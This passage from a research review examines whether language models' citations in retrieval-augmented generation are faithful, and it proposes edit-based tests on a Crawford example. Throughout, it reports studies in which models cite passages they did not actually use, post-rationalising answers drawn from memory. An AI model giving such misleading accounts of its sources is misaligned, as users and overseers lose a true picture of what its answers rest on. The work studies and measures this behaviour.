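Most of the recent experiments concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer with numbered citations to them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

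Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the passage. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalised if the model drew the answer from its training and then selected a passage that agreed, even though the output is the same in both cases.

Wallat and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than is usual for rationales, where a bad reason can be reported faithfully. *CiteCheck* (2025), a Chinese dataset, uses "citation faithfulness" for whether a passage supports a claim, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. A system can therefore score well on "faithfulness" in an evaluation that did not test whether it used the passages.

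Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one from other evidence or from memory. This is hard to test because the answer can stay the same even when the citation is faithful. The second condition, which is easier to test, is that adding irrelevant material should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

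### Moving a citation with a few copied words

To test the second condition, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to another passage and ran the model again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

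The 57% measures how often a citation responds to copied words, though it is often quoted as the share of citations that are unfaithful. It leaves out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear. If we count those as non-responses, the rate falls to between 36% and 40%. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so the new citation may have been added to the original one instead of replacing it.

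Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and required exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four consecutive words from the model's sentence into another passage, and used the same context without the copied words as a control. The table shows the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage because of those words.

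| Dataset | Copied into a retrieved but uncited passage | Copied into a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia questions) | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth (web passages) | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The control matters most when the model has already cited the altered passage for another sentence. Without the copied words, all of these answers cited that passage somewhere, so the 79% to 90% that did so after the copying is not evidence that the copied words attracted citations. Counting only citations for the sentence in question, the copied words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. The four words also recur in 60% to 74% of answers even without the copying, so their reappearance does not show that the model read the copy.

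In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the context. They conclude that the model knew the answer all along. But they did not ask the question without any passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answer came from memory or from the article. The model may have taken the answer from the article both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites the edited summary, since the summary now contains the added words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

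The study ran the same test on three search agents that other groups had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to search for their own.

### Contradicting the fact in every passage

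A more direct way to detect answers that come from memory is to change the passages so that they contradict the model's original answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, and five passages per question. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number, and from the passages if it gave the new one.

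| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models nearly always cited passages, about as often for answers from memory as for answers from the passages. When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the film's date as 1977 and cited three passages, although the edited passages gave 1952.

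The results depended heavily on details of the edit. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the original year. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate for this model fell to 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years instead of the usual 18 to 40, and rose to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

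A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, and it may well have used the passage when the date was right. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradiction. In about a quarter of all cases, their largest model's output reported the altered date but also included an objection to it. They count these answers as coming from the passages. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

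Abbas and colleagues checked what the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already knew by asking it each question without any passages. It could produce the number unaided for 220 answers. In the main test, 13.2% of those answers came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the other 205. So the model was more likely to resist the edited passages when it already knew the number, but it still followed them in 191 of the 220 cases. The edit changes every copy of the number at once, so redundant passages can't hide its effect, but the test also can't show which of several passages the model used.

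Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the answers from memory with NLI models, which judge whether a passage supports a statement. The NLI models did no better than chance. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect failure on ordinary documents, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted those answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the original number. Of the answers that came from the passages and had citations, 96.5% cited a passage containing their number. Searching the cited text for the answer's number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the NLI models were evidently poor at noticing a changed date.

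### Removing passages and adding copies

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested one passage at a time on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to need two articles. The model received five passages and listed the ones it had used. Where possible, Jain and Vedam chose a listed passage that annotators had also marked, then removed it, replaced it with a passage that did not support the answer, or added a second copy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

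| Model and number of questions | Original | Removed | Replaced | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, 200 questions | 58.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2, 100 questions | 69.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |

The passages that the models listed mattered on average. As a control, Qwen answered without any passages and got 22% right. But Jain and Vedam did not separate the questions that the model could answer without passages from those it couldn't, so when an answer stayed the same after a removal, we can't tell whether the model relied on memory or on another passage.

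Jain and Vedam tested redundancy on 51 questions for which the system had retrieved both annotated passages. In 13.7% of these, removing either passage alone was harmless, but removing both made the answer fail. This pattern indicates that either passage was enough, just as either R1 or R2 is enough for the classifier, although the paper calls the two passages complementary and describes them as jointly necessary.

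Adding a copy left Qwen's accuracy unchanged but slightly changed which passages it reported using. Jain and Vedam did not then edit the original while leaving the copy intact, a test that would have shown whether the model could switch to the copy.

Using masking to build a benchmark can also filter out questions whose evidence is repeated. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a long-document benchmark whose builders masked each part of a page, kept the part that mattered most to the answer, and dropped ambiguous questions. The benchmark retained 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once but only 37% of those whose fact also appeared elsewhere. A method that does well on such a benchmark has therefore been tested less on documents like Crawford's.

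### What attracts a citation

When two passages support the same statement, the model's choice of which to cite may depend on something other than which one it used. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied this choice with GPT-5.4, which had searched the web to answer everyday questions. They found 113 pairs of pages where both pages supported the same fact. They rewrote one page either as prose or with headings and lists, kept the rest of the search record fixed, and had the model write its final answer again.

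The page with headings and lists received 0.5 more citations per answer, from a base of about 2.7, while the competing page lost almost none. The results were too uncertain to show whether the rewriting affected the model's chance of citing the page at all. The rewriting changed some wording as well as the layout, and a model may actually make more use of a well-organised page. Selvam and Ghosh measured only the visible citations, so their results show that presentation affects how many citations a page receives, but not that the extra citations were undeserved.

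van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. They then swapped internal activity between the two runs and measured whether the model preferred to open a citation or end the sentence. The decision to cite depended heavily on components that seem to match a name in the question with the same name in the document. Strengthening the components that favoured citing by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

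They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. The experiment supports this for short questions with one document, where the model only has to decide whether to cite. On HotpotQA, strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so they affect answers as well as citations.

### When memory and the document agree

In ordinary use, the document usually agrees with what the model remembers. FEVER's documents, for example, come from Wikipedia, which is commonly included in language models' training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, note that when the two agree, the output looks the same whether the model read the answer or recalled it. They compared the internal states of nine models with and without a document and could often tell whether the document came from before or after the training data. But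 a model that saw a document in training may still take the answer from the copy in front of it, and they say their method cannot certify the source of an individual answer.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to label each answer as coming from memory or from the context. When either source alone was enough to produce the answer, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. These labels may be right, but we have no independent way to check them in such cases.

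Methods that work from the output have the same difficulty. The best of the ten that Abbas and colleagues compared measure how much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed number. Their own method averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 0.78 overall but 0.65 on numbers the model could already produce without the passages. They conclude that the method detects whether the model could already produce the number, not whether it used the passages.

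Redundant evidence can even be mistaken for memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a method that removes one part of the context at a time and records the fall in the log-probability of the answer, $s_i$. It ignores negative values and computes each part's share:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\max(s_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(s_j, 0)}$$

With *k* parts, the method counts a part as a source in the context if its share is at least 1/*k*, and otherwise attributes it to the model's memory. If no single removal lowers the probability, the method attributes every part to memory. Suppose a model gives "supports" a probability of 0.9 with R1, R2 or both, and 0.1 with neither. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so the method attributes everything to memory, even though removing both sentences from the document would lower the probability to 0.1.

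### A test on the Crawford document

We can combine these edits into a test for a model that answers "supports" and quotes R1. The model may answer "supports", "refutes" or "cannot tell", and we instruct it to use only the document.

First, we ask the model, without giving it the document, whether Crawford married four times, then ask separately about three and five times. A model that answers yes only to four probably learned the answer in training, while one that answers yes to all three tends to answer yes whatever the number. Running the model on only the claim and R1, as in predict-select-verify, would not help, because a model that learned the answer in training could pass with any sentence in place of R1.

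Next, we edit the document, keeping the changes small because implausible ones affect models' answers less. We change R1 to give three marriages and reduce the divorces in R2 from three to two. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Edit | It relied on R1 | It relied on R2 | It used both, and either is enough | It relied on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 deleted | supports, if R2 or memory takes over | supports | supports | supports |
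| R1 changed to three | refutes | supports | unclear | supports |
| R2 changed to three | supports | refutes | unclear | supports |
| both changed to three | refutes | refutes | refutes | supports |
| both deleted | cannot tell, or supports if memory takes over | same | same | supports |

Here too, we learn more by contradicting a sentence than by deleting it, and we can also check which sentence the model quotes afterwards. If we change R1 to say the opposite and the model still answers "supports" and quotes R1, the quotation contradicts the answer and can't be the basis for it. If the model still answers "supports" but now quotes R2, it may have relied on R2 from the start, or it may have switched to R2 because of the conflict.

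The test also needs edits that should not change the answer. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) specifies in advance the correct response to each kind of edit. Paraphrases and irrelevant additions must leave the answer unchanged. If an edit changes a value, both the answer and the quoted text must change to match. After a deletion, the model may either give another supported line of evidence or say that the evidence is insufficient.

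We need to run the model several times on each version of the document. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. If a model answers "supports" in 90% of runs with or without an edit, one run before the edit and one run after it will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and we could mistake this for an effect of the edit. Settings that make the output repeatable remove this noise, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output, so the paraphrases are still necessary.

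If changing R1 alters the answer, we can test the effect of redundancy by inserting a copy of the original R1 elsewhere and changing R1 again. If the model now keeps its original answer, we know that a second source can hide this model's reliance on a sentence. To test for memory, we can replace Crawford with an invented actress in both the claim and the document. The model can't remember her marriages, so if it follows the edits for her but not for Crawford, memory is the likely reason.

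The result is ambiguous if the model answers "refutes" only when we change both sentences. Either sentence alone may have been enough for its original answer, or the model may have used its memory to settle the conflict whenever the two disagreed. Testing with the invented actress can help, but only by showing how the model handles a conflict when it has no memory to draw on.

The model's answers after the edits don't settle whether a model that has facts about Crawford in memory took its original answer from there or from the document, because the edits create a disagreement between the two that did not exist before. If the model answers "refutes" after both changes, the document can override its memory, but it may still have answered from memory when the two agreed. If it answers "supports" after both changes, its memory can override the document, but it may have taken the original answer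 from R1 and disregarded only the false version.
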